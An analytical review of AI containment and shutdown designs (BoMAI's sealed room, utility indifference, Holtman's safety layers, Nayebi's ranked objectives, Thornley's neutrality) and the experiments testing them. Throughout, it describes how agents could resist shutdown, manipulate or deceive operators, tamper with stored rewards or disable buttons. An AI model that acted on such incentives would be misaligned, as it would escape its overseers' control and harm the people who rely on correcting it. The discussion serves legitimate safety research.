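BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with one door and a human operator. At each step it displays a short text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to leave early, but the episode then ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero reward for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator is inside and the door is locked again. The computer has no connection to the outside world, and the plans for the room include layers of glass, concrete and near-vacuum to keep even sound from getting out.

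Cohen and colleagues argue from this setup in four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given every reward for that episode.
4. So affecting the outside world cannot help the agent get the reward it cares about.

For example, suppose the agent persuades the operator to go out and build it a powerful robot. The robot would arrive too late to change the reward for this episode, and the agent gives no weight to reward in the next one.

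The operator's role is to grade tasks that nobody knows how to grade automatically, such as proposing a promising research agenda. An automatic grader could handle simpler tasks. Cohen and colleagues write that "having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". If anything, the operator is a weak point, since a person who walks out of the room is the agent's only route to the outside world.

A second person, the mentor, matters more for safety. In some episodes the mentor chooses the actions, and the agent learns from what happens. The probability of such an episode is the smaller of 1 and η · IG, where IG is the information the agent expects to gain and η is a constant. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's share of episodes falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as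 the mentor would. In the discussion under an online draft, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Michael Cohen explained that a person is needed because an agent that explored out of its own curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code".

### Removing the room or the episode limit

Suppose the designers keep the episodes but connect the computer to the internet. The agent still optimizes only for reward in the current episode, but it can now act on the outside world before the episode ends. If it can seize control of its reward within that time, it has an incentive to do so.

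Now suppose they seal the room again but build an agent that cares about later episodes. Like a farsighted oracle, it can use its answers in one episode to raise its rewards in later ones. The walls don't stop this plan, because the operator carries it out after leaving the room.

The argument therefore fails if either the room or the episode limit fails. The room can still be a backup against narrower dangers. For example, a farsighted agent can't copy itself directly to another computer without a connection.

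The rule that opening the door ends the episode is also a joint requirement. Without it, the operator could leave, act on the agent's advice, and come back to give the remaining rewards. The reward for the steps lost when the episode ends early could be any fixed number, as with the counterfactual oracle, but here a high number would give the agent a reason to drive the operator out.

Zero has the opposite drawback. Dai gave the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The agent might falsely answer "no", because a "yes" would make the operator leave and the agent would lose the rest of its reward. Dai suggested letting the operator enter a single reward for the whole episode at any time, which would partly solve the problem.

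### When the reward is a number in memory

The four-step argument describes how the room really works, but BoMAI acts on what it has learned about the room. It considers a vast set of world-models, which are programs that predict the text and reward that follow each action, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable model and plans with it.

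Two of these models define the reward differently. In model A, it is the number the operator types. In model B, it is the number the computer's memory will hold for that step a year later. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been the same, so both models have made the same predictions.

But the two models lead to different plans. An agent that uses model B has a reason to trick the operator into leaving the room and then starting a process that changes the stored number to 1. In model B, the reward can still change for another year after the door opens, so the process would not start too late to affect it.

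More experience doesn't settle the matter. By Bayes' rule, the relative probability of the two models is

P(B | history) / P(A | history) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(history | B) / P(history | A)]

The last factor stays at 1 as long as nobody tampers with the memory. If B starts out more probable than A, it remains more probable however long the agent runs.

So an agent that cares only about the current episode can still want power outside a perfectly sealed room. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't guarantee that the agent will behave nicely. The flaw is easy to miss, and Cohen said in the discussion that it took months to notice. The four steps are persuasive in plain English, and nothing in them suggests model B. The clearest benefit of the formal treatment is that someone has to specify which models the agent can choose from and why it would choose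 the right one, which reveals model B.

### From an amnesia antechamber to a memory penalty

Cohen's 2019 draft dealt with model B by adding an "amnesia antechamber" and a prior (a set of starting probabilities) that favored fast world-models. The antechamber would have made the operator forget what had just happened in the room. The draft also limited each model's computation. Model B has to work out what will happen outside before it can output a reward, so Cohen tried to make such models either start with a lower probability or run out of computation.

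That version needed four assumptions. The Useless Computation Assumption was, roughly, that a model does unnecessary computation if it simulates outside events to predict a reward. The Natural Prior Assumption, later renamed the No Grue Assumption, excluded models that predict well for a long time and then change their behavior. Cohen said the agent might be safe without the amnesia, but that there was no known way to show it. The proof therefore relied on the antechamber, but whether the antechamber also made the agent safer was an open question.

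The published version, which appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2020, drops the antechamber and both of these assumptions. It limits the memory that a world-model can use during an episode. Each model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One of its work tapes is unlimited but stays frozen while an episode is running. The other is always available but has only ℓ cells. Between episodes the machine can use the unlimited tape, but it can't output any rewards. The prior gives each model a weight proportional to

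β^ℓ, where 0 < β < 1

so a model that needs more memory during the episode starts out less probable.

Model A only has to keep track of the room during the episode. It can work out what happened outside later, when it can use the unlimited tape without penalty. Model B needs the outside events before it can output the reward, so it has to fit them on the short tape. Suppose this takes 20 extra cells and β is 0.5. The penalty then makes B about a million times less probable than A, leaving aside any other differences in their starting weights. Bayes' rule keeps this ratio fixed as long as both models make the same predictions, so A, the good model, keeps its advantage in the same way a bad model did earlier.

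Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, also count the machine's internal states. Doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more tape cell, so if only the tape were penalized, a model could store information in its states without penalty.

### The theorem and the evidence for its main assumption

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts corresponds to something real that doesn't depend on the outside effects of the agent's actions in that episode. Model A is benign and model B isn't. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. They then prove that

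lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onward, every model the agent picks is benign) = 1

The proof combines three claims. The agent's chosen model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate. If β is small enough, it also probably ends up using no more memory than the perfectly accurate model. By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would use more memory than that, so the chosen model must be benign.

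The proof requires all three claims. Cohen and colleagues derive the first two, assuming that the agent assigns some starting probability to the true environment, but they have to assume the third. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

They looked for evidence for the third claim on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each of ten tasks, they picked, from the neural-network agents that scored above the median, the one whose widest hidden layer was narrowest. They used that layer's width as a stand-in for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a stand-in for the size of the environment.

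| Task | State variables | Width of network |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 24 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Two-legged walker | 24 | 400 |
| Two-legged walker, hard version | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments generally had wider networks, but one walking task's network is four times as wide as the other's, even though the two tasks have the same number of variables. Width must therefore depend on something besides the size of the environment, such as the task's difficulty or the designer's choices.

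A general trend would also be too weak to establish the assumption, which covers *every* accurate model that isn't benign. A single compact exception could break the proof. Cohen and colleagues say their evidence is preliminary and doesn't settle the matter. They suggest a closer test, comparing the memory needed for one environment with that needed for a larger one that contains it.

### A public review with cash prizes

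Cohen opened the draft to public criticism before allowing anyone to cite it. He offered a prize pool of $15 per comment, up to $365, to be divided according to quality. The full $365 went to eight prizes, including three for Dai totaling $180, three for Christiano totaling $145, and $20 for David Krueger's comment on the Useless Computation Assumption. Krueger argued that a model that already simulates the operator thinking about the future might reuse that work when it simulates the future itself, so the computation wouldn't be wasted.

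One of Christiano's prizes, for $90, concerned the draft's preference for fast models. The draft penalized the time a world-model took to run, but not the time needed to produce its description. If an honest simulation of the room takes at least 10¹⁵ steps, and each step multiplies its weight by 0.999, the penalty reduces its weight by a factor of at least about e^(10¹²). A rival model could avoid nearly all of the penalty if its predictions for the first *N* episodes were computed in advance and stored in a table, which would make its description slightly longer.

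Christiano estimated that the penalty would have its intended effect only when *N* exceeded the busy beaver number for 10¹². Busy beaver numbers grow faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the penalty would never have worked in practice. The theorem still held because it describes only what happens eventually. Cohen accepted the criticism and changed the prior, then replaced it in the published version.

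Dai's largest prize, $120, was for suggesting that the shortest accurate world-model might be a program that simulates a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings could work out how to predict the operator, do so accurately for a while, and then change their predictions to take control of the agent. Cohen thought that such a program would lose to one that made the same predictions without simulating the beings. Dai replied that the direct program might have a longer description. Another participant pointed out that the theorem allowed the beings to cause trouble any finite number of times, since each bad prediction would only make their model less probable.

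### Did the theorem need the amnesia?

Christiano also questioned whether the proof needed any device to deal with memory. Suppose the agent acts on model B by trying to alter the stored rewards. The two models now predict different rewards, so the result is evidence about which one is right. Each wrong prediction makes B less probable, and the agent stops acting on B after a finite number of them. The theorem describes only long-run behavior.

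At first Cohen objected that the agent might never test the predictions on which the models differ. If the agent never tampers with the memory, B never makes a mistake and never loses probability. Christiano agreed, but replied that B is then harmless, because the agent isn't acting on it. (A bad model could also put the agent off a good action by predicting a low reward for it. The mentor's episodes should expose that mistake if they include such actions.)

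Cohen saw the point and explained that the proof was also meant to make the agent safe for reasons that didn't require dangerous behavior along the way. Christiano replied that this intuitive goal was stronger than the theorem, that the theorem probably didn't need the amnesia, and that the amnesia probably didn't secure the stronger goal either. Many other things resemble the computer's memory and could cause the same trouble, and the proof would exclude them only by the same appeal to the long run.

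Cohen accepted that this could happen to a proof but denied that it had happened here. Cohen argued that the amnesia would make the agent's predictions about unsafe plans benign without anyone testing them. Otherwise the agent would learn by trial and error, which would include trying unsafe plans. Cohen thought the proof also satisfactorily handled any other kinds of bad model there might be.

Christiano seems right about the behavior the theorem guarantees. But trial and error is a poor substitute for a safeguard when one trial could be a successful attempt to seize power. Christiano's argument also assumes that nobody corrupts the memory. If the agent changed a stored reward to 1, its records would match model B's prediction exactly, and B would become *more* probable. The published theorem is also about the models the agent uses, whereas a guarantee that the agent eventually stops acting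 on B would still allow it to keep believing B.

The exchange shows a limit of testing a safeguard by removing it from an argument and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. The theorem might still hold without the amnesia, but only because it doesn't distinguish an agent that never tries anything dangerous from one that tries and later stops. To learn whether a safeguard contributes something, a reader has to check that the theorem's conclusion describes the protection they care about.

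### Belief in the box and a working box

A commenter on the draft liked the distinction between an agent that *can't* influence the outside world and one that *believes* it can't, and wondered whether the belief might be enough without a working box.

The agent's belief protects more directly than the box does. An agent that has no use for outside events won't look for a leak, but one that uses model B may look for ways to influence the outside world through the operator, even in a perfect box. However, BoMAI has to learn its beliefs. If outside events could affect its reward during an episode, an accurate model would have to include them. The memory penalty would then no longer favor a model that ignores them, because the accurate model would need the extra memory too.

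An agent in a leaky box could stay harmless as long as it never discovered the leak. But Cohen and colleagues argue that their agent would keep doing its task even if it became omniscient, in which case it would know about any leak. The box matters because it makes the agent correct in believing that there is no leak.

Cohen and colleagues also describe a variant with a false belief built in. In each episode, the operator gives a probability for some future event, and the agent tries to make that forecast accurate. The agent consults a log of how earlier events turned out, but it predicts the log's future entries as if its own actions could never affect them, which removes its motive to rig the events. They still put the agent in the box because the false belief applies only to the events in the log. Without the box, the agent would have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with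 a better forecaster.

Another commenter thought the agent was safe because it could get full reward by manipulating the operator, and so would never try anything harder, such as breaking out. On this view the room hardly matters, and an operator who is harder to fool makes the agent more dangerous. Cohen disagreed, saying that the agent is safe because it has no goals outside the room, which depends on the box being secure.

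The dispute affects whether designers should follow Cohen's suggestion to divide the room in two, so that a second operator could watch the first and end the episode at any sign of hypnosis. If Cohen is right, this makes the agent more useful without making it less safe, but if the commenter is right, it removes the main protection. The proof supports Cohen as long as the room stays sealed, since none of its steps depends on how easily the operator can be fooled. If the seal fails, the commenter has a point, because a gullible operator could then be a backup. It would be an odd one, since it would protect people by giving the agent an easier way to cheat.

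### Convincing answers and a manipulated operator

The agent's reward depends on what the operator thinks of its answer, so it has a reason to be convincing and only an indirect reason to be correct. Christiano considered this the main obstacle to using such a system in competition with others. Cohen and colleagues reply that a wrong answer from an unambitious agent isn't catastrophic, so people can experiment until the answers improve. For example, they could ask for a proposal in one episode and the best argument against it in the next.

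Dai was not persuaded, because the argument against the proposal would also be optimized to sound good. The operators would need a rebuttal to that, then a reply to the rebuttal, and so on through an exponentially growing tree of arguments. The 2021 paper therefore describes a version in which two agents debate in the room. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither gains by sending the operator out to interfere.

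Manipulation is harder to dismiss. Dai put the probability above 0.9 that, with long enough episodes and answers, the agent's best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it. The agent has no reason to care what a manipulated operator does afterward, but Dai worried that the operator might leave the room and spread very persuasive bad ideas that permanently damaged humanity's prospects. Cohen answered that an outcome as surprising as a catastrophe is unlikely unless something is optimizing for it. That is a reasonable argument about probabilities, but the theorem doesn't establish it, because the theorem concerns the agent's motive to affect the outside world and doesn't limit its accidental effects.

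Dai also objected to calling an agent "benign" if it would hack the operator's mind for reward, and won $20 for the comment. Cohen replaced "benign" with "unambitious" in the title but kept "benign" as a technical term for world-models.

A related risk is that the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no incentive to call off the threat afterward. Cohen and colleagues think such a threat would lack credibility, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing. This depends on the operator recognizing the threat, because an operator who unknowingly carries out a harmful plan can't decide to do nothing.

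The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent takes to become unambitious. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The mentor could teach it this in the first episodes. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is informal, and it covers the period when a mistake would matter most.

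Nobody could run the algorithm, because its set of world-models has to include the true environment, so the agent must simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. Cohen and colleagues compare the design to minimax, an impractical method that searches every move in a game and that preceded strong game-playing programs. They hope designers of practical systems can borrow the algorithm's safety features. Cohen added in the discussion that each approximation would need a new check, because it might introduce subprograms with their own goals.

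## The shutdown button: correction terms, separate goals and indifference

In the oracle designs, shutdown ends each episode automatically. A shutdown button lets people stop a long-running agent whenever they see it going wrong. The button protects them only if the agent doesn't interfere with it, but an agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by staying on, so it has a reason to disable the button or persuade people not to press it.

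Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four broad requirements for an agent that accepts correction. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It shouldn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it should preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. For the narrower problem of the button, they ask for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes for the agent) with five properties:

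1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the third property from this list, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

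### Utility indifference

Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 3. If the agent expects a 50% chance that someone will press the button, its expected utility is 6.5, and it would give up as much as 3.5 in utility to block the button. A bonus of 7 whenever it shuts down makes both outcomes worth 10, so blocking the button gains it nothing. If blocking reduces its utility by even 0.1, the agent does better by leaving the button alone.

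*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this correction with the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. Normally the AI would have to seize the explosives before it defected. If it valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully, it would probably skip that step, since a simpler plan has less chance of failing. The correction only removes the AI's motive to interfere with the explosives, so they still have to work to stop it.

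Soares and colleagues write the correction for an action *a* as

f(a) = 𝔼(U_N | not pressed; a) − 𝔼(U_S | pressed; a)

where U_N scores normal operation and U_S scores shutdown. In the example this is 10 − 3 = 7. The agent needs both terms. Without the first, shutdown would be worth 3 − 3 = 0 and the agent would block the button. Without the second, shutdown would be worth 3 + 10 = 13, and the agent would want people to press the button, perhaps enough to do something alarming. The correction also has to change with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins a lottery and continuing becomes worth 50, a fixed bonus of 7 leaves shutdown worth only 10.

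The correction also has to be based on the right comparison. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that, on shutdown, gives the agent the reward it expected from the moment it reached the button onward. Suppose the route past the button leads to a reward of 6 and a detour around it leads to 8. The agent would be indifferent to a button press once it reached the button, but it still takes the detour for the higher reward.

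### What the correction leaves out

Now suppose the button's wiring is wearing out, and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent makes the repair, continuing is worth 9.9, and the correction makes shutdown worth 9.9 too. If it lets the wiring fail, it keeps the full 10, so it won't make the repair.

Soares and colleagues show why scoring a bad shutdown very low doesn't fix this, using the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy building machinery. Suppose that making the machines stop safely on command lowers the agent's score by 0.1, and that a shutdown in which they keep running scores −100.

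| | Continuing | Shutdown, uncorrected | Correction | Shutdown, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop on command | 9.9 | 3 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the command | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The correction grows to cancel the damage, so the agent saves its 0.1 and leaves the machines running. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the saving or how bad the shutdown. The agent meets the first requirement, because it shuts itself down when someone presses the button, but it fails the fourth completely. It also fails the broader requirement to repair broken safety measures. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Utility indifference* lists preserving the switch as one of the method's aims, but this correction doesn't achieve it.

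The second and third requirements are only partly met. The agent won't give anything up to change the chance of a press, but it can still gain by choosing which outcomes lead to a press. Suppose a coin toss will bring it 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The correction compensates it for shutdown as though heads were certain, so it expects 10. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. By the same reasoning, the agent would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads.

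Both failures occur because, until the agent sees whether someone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will. It therefore places no value on equipment that matters only in a shutdown.

Soares and colleagues object to penalizing the agent for deceiving people, blocking the button or building agents without one. They argue that an agent with a motive to deceive would search for methods that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil, and think designers should remove the motive instead. This is a good reason not to rely on penalties alone, but it doesn't show that a penalty adds nothing when designers have only partly removed the motive.

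### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent can obey every shutdown command and still do harm, if nobody gives the command in time. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt address this in *Human Control* (2023) with a property they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions, which can be put informally as follows:

- **Obedience:** if the person asks for shutdown, the agent shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect stopping to be better than continuing. The agent has to keep them well enough informed to do this.
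- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average.

Together these three conditions guarantee that people can expect to be no worse off with the agent than without it, and the guarantee requires all three. Suppose an action would harm people and shutdown would not. If the person approves every request without reading it, even a perfectly obedient agent will do the harm. The harm also occurs if the person is attentive but the agent ignores the shutdown command. And a surgical robot that stops instantly on command may injure the patient by stopping.

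*Human Control* also describes causal indifference, which removes the agent's incentive to influence the instruction but leaves it with a reason to prepare. Suppose the agent in the machinery example treats the chance of a press as 1% and outside its control. It would lose about 103 if the button were pressed, so making the machines stop safely is worth about 1 to it, ten times what it gives up to do so. Under utility indifference, the agent has no such reason to prepare, because it acts as if a press will never happen.

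### Holtman's safety layers

Shutdown is a crude form of correction, since people often want to fix an agent's goal and let it carry on. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, wraps the agent in a safety layer with an input terminal for the people who switched it on. They can use the terminal in three ways, each meant for a different problem. They can close loopholes they discover in the agent's goals and constraints, direct the agent toward new goals if their needs change, or force it to switch itself off, which helps if they see something going wrong but don't know how to repair it.

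All of this gives the agent a reason to control the terminal, for example by deceiving, restraining or attacking the people who use it. Another part of the layer is meant to counter that incentive. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes it as a term in the utility function that cancels the expected effect of changing the agent's goal. If a new goal would lower the agent's expected utility from 10 to 4, the term adds 6. This applies utility indifference to every kind of correction instead of only to shutdown.

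The off command is a backup for the other two commands, because people can still stop an agent whose goal they can't repair. But all three commands go through one terminal and depend on the agent not interfering with it. If the correction term fails, the agent may take control of the terminal and block all three at once. This design lacks the kind of independence that a nuclear plant gets from having two separate shutdown systems.

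Holtman then wraps the layer around a learning system, which might be an existing machine learning method or a much more capable future one. The proved safety properties hold from the moment the agent first runs, which is an advantage over BoMAI, whose theorem covers only what happens eventually.

Holtman's earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), proves that such a layer works in "non-hostile universes", where nothing is strong enough to break its safety features. It leaves open how the agent should degrade after a successful attack. This is a large gap for defense in depth, because backups matter most after another safeguard has failed.

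Researchers also disagree about whether the agent would maintain the layer. The 2019 paper finds that its agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose proposal appears below, groups Holtman's agents with Armstrong's and objects that they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. Both claims could be true if the agent protects the software that defines its goal but neglects equipment it would need only in a shutdown.

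### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

A correction term balances shutdown against the agent's task. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries instead to make safety outrank the task. In the simplest version there is one round, and the assistant has an action in mind. It can act at once, which disables the off switch. It can wait for a person to approve the action or turn it off. Or it can switch itself off. It can also send the person messages. Five separate scores apply:

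1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** 0 if the assistant leaves the off switch as usable as before, and as low as −1 if it doesn't.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** 0 if the assistant leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and as low as −1 if it doesn't.
5. **Task:** ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

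The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of the scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that success on a lower objective can't make up for failure on a higher one:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c|)α₅

Here c is the mildest nonzero penalty for impact. If B is 1 and c is −0.5, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. In the worst case, an assistant that waits lies, has the greatest possible impact and fails at its task, for a total of 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2. That is still higher than the best total the proof allows for an assistant that acts without permission, which is −10 + 6 + 1 = −3.

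Nayebi's first theorem says that every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Only then does it do its task as well as it can. A second theorem allows for mistakes in learning the scores and in planning. With the weights above, suppose the learned total is wrong by at most 0.01 and the assistant's plan falls short of the best one by at most 0.01. The combined error is 0.01 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the chance of a safety failure is at most

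(1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5) × 0.05 = 0.16

The three fractions cover acting without permission, lying and causing lasting side effects. They are added together, roughly as failure chances are when several requirements must all be met. In the theorem, none of the three is a backup for another.

The guarantees are much weaker over many rounds, because the proof then requires each safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total the assistant can score in a round and γ is the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. Nayebi notes that if γ is 1/2 or more, no increase in the top weight is enough, and suggests capping the rewards. But γ actually has to be below 1/10, because the margin for low impact is always less than α₄ and the ordering of the weights makes M more than 4.5 times α₄. An agent with such a low γ gives little weight to later rounds, so the theorem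 comes close to assuming an episodic agent. The assistant may still be safe with a larger γ, but this proof doesn't cover that case.

The multi-round guarantee that people benefit is weaker still. It requires the task score to be at least B in every safe situation, but B is also the highest possible score, and when the score equals B the formula allows no error. So the guarantee covers only an assistant that learns, plans and does its task perfectly.

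Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate the requirements, though checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. Nayebi called the framework the first "implementable" one in the 2025 version, but says in the version for a 2026 workshop that the results aren't a turn-key solution for current language models.

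### Whether separation shows what each part contributes

Because the objectives are separate, a reader can delete one and check whether the proof still holds. The step that rules out lies fails without the truthfulness objective, but deleting the switch-access objective changes nothing in the single round. Nayebi argues that an assistant that waits never disables the switch, and the deference score already makes it wait, so the switch-access objective is redundant under the design's assumptions. It could still be a backup if training got the deference score wrong, because it would penalize an action that disabled the switch.

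This kind of check is hard to do on a single reward learned from people's ratings, because nobody can identify which part of it represents honesty. Separating the goals therefore makes the argument easier to examine. It also shows that the low-impact score is a partial backup, since Nayebi relies on it to block messages that are true but lead people toward irreversible mistakes.

Separate scores can still share a fault. Nayebi allows the measure of whether the off switch works to appear in both the switch-access score and the low-impact score, so an error in that measure corrupts both. The assistant also still maximizes a single sum. Nayebi proves that no single reward can secure all five requirements in every environment that includes, among other things, an action that overwrites all later rewards with a very high number. Such an action could overwrite a weighted sum as well, even though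 the weight gaps are meant to avoid this result. The multi-round theorem rules this out by assuming that rewards stay within a fixed limit.

### Thornley's incomplete preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goal. Designers would train the agent to have no preference between shutting down and continuing, rather than balancing one against the other.

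The first concerns trajectories, which are possible courses of events up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, such as a day in which it makes five paperclips to a day in which it makes four. But it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, and chooses between them at random. Adding one more paperclip to the shorter trajectory still leaves it without a preference, whereas a small bonus would create a preference in an agent that was merely indifferent. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete.

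In the second step, Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. If an ice cream shop picks your flavor by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavors, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel. Similarly, the agent won't give anything up to make a long trajectory more likely than a short one. Thornley calls this neutrality.

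The third step applies neutrality to shutdown. Suppose the agent can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it:

| | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for early and late shutdown. Allowing it yields one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent allows it. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists when some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one.

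### Objections to neutrality

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal. An exception would be an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. These backups would add protection against an agent that isn't looking for them.

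Another exception arises if the agent treats successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If resisting and surviving would suggest that it can make ten paperclips later instead of two, resistance looks better at the longer length, and neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that such an agent would put as little effort as possible into resisting, because surviving that way would be even stronger evidence of power, and that its resistance would therefore probably fail.

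Designers can also train the agent to dislike resisting shutdown. That dislike might be too weak and patchy to stop a determined agent. But the argument that a neutral agent won't resist requires only that resistance have some downside for the agent, and even a weak dislike can provide one. A dislike that would fail as the only safeguard can therefore be useful when combined with neutrality.

Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, honest work earns $1 now and theft earns $2, but theft raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%. An agent that avoids early shutdown earns another $100. Work therefore earns $100 on average and theft $3, but the neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. This works for mistakes that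 people can survive and notice, but less well for an act that does irreversible damage before anyone reaches the button.

A neutral agent may also try to manage the news. Before a coin toss, it may build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the toss brings good news, since that raises the average payoff among the trajectories that last longer. Thornley expects agents to avoid most such commitments because of what they would have to give up to make them.

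In an online discussion of the training experiments, a reader asked whether a neutral agent might create subagents that resist shutdown. The reply conceded that the structure of the agent's preferences doesn't guarantee that it won't. An agent that copied itself would produce neutral copies, and one that trained a different kind of agent would face its own alignment problem. Hiding what it was doing also wouldn't be worthwhile for the agent. But an agent that could start up an existing model that nobody had trained to be neutral would avoid most of the alignment problem.

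### The training experiments

*Towards shutdownable agents* reports tests of a reward that shrinks the more often an agent has already chosen the same trajectory length. Over 32 attempts at the same task, the agent gets the most reward by choosing a mix of lengths and performing well at each.

The first tests used small agents that collected coins in a grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. On new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 on a measure of how randomly they chose between shorter and longer runs. They also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available in a run of the length they chose than agents with an ordinary reward did.

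The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Training lowered the probability that Qwen assigned to the longer trajectories from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's from 0.789 to 0.502. The harder test used 500 prompts of a kind the models hadn't been trained on. Each offered a chance to delay shutdown by giving something up, as in the paperclip example.

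| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

This is encouraging evidence for the second step of the argument, because the models had trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent *never* pays. A model that always takes its most likely option would come close to never paying. A model that samples its choices and has a 30% chance of paying each time would pay at least once in ten independent decisions about 97% of the time.

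The control tests also suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen favored delaying shutdown when the delay brought a better score at every length, as a neutral agent should. Llama became reluctant to delay shutdown even then, so it may have learned a general aversion to influencing shutdown. In an earlier experiment, the researchers told the model outright in its prompts that it could influence a human overseer, and training cut how often it did so from 91% to 47%. None of these models had a realistic opportunity to resist shutdown. The researchers plan to test more capable agents and to check whether, as they hypothesize, neutrality is easier to instill robustly than good goals.

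### Removing parts from the four designs

| Design | Part removed | Result | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Correction term | The agent gains by blocking the button | Joint requirement with the button |
| Holtman's layer | Off command | People can still repair the goal | Backup, through a shared terminal |
| Nayebi's objectives | Truthfulness | The assistant may lie to win approval | Joint requirement |
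| Nayebi's objectives | Switch access | The single-round proof still holds | Restatement |
| Thornley's proposal | Any cost of resisting | Neutrality no longer rules out resistance | Joint requirement |
| Thornley's proposal | Trained aversion | The agent still allows shutdown if resisting uses resources | Backup for the cost premise |

A designer might want to combine several of these. The worn wiring is a good test of how much that would add. The indifferent agent won't pay 0.1 to repair it. Neither will the neutral agent, because a working button only makes early shutdown more likely, and it never pays to shift that probability. (It can have a reason to make machines stop safely after a command arrives, because that affects how good a trajectory of a given length is.)

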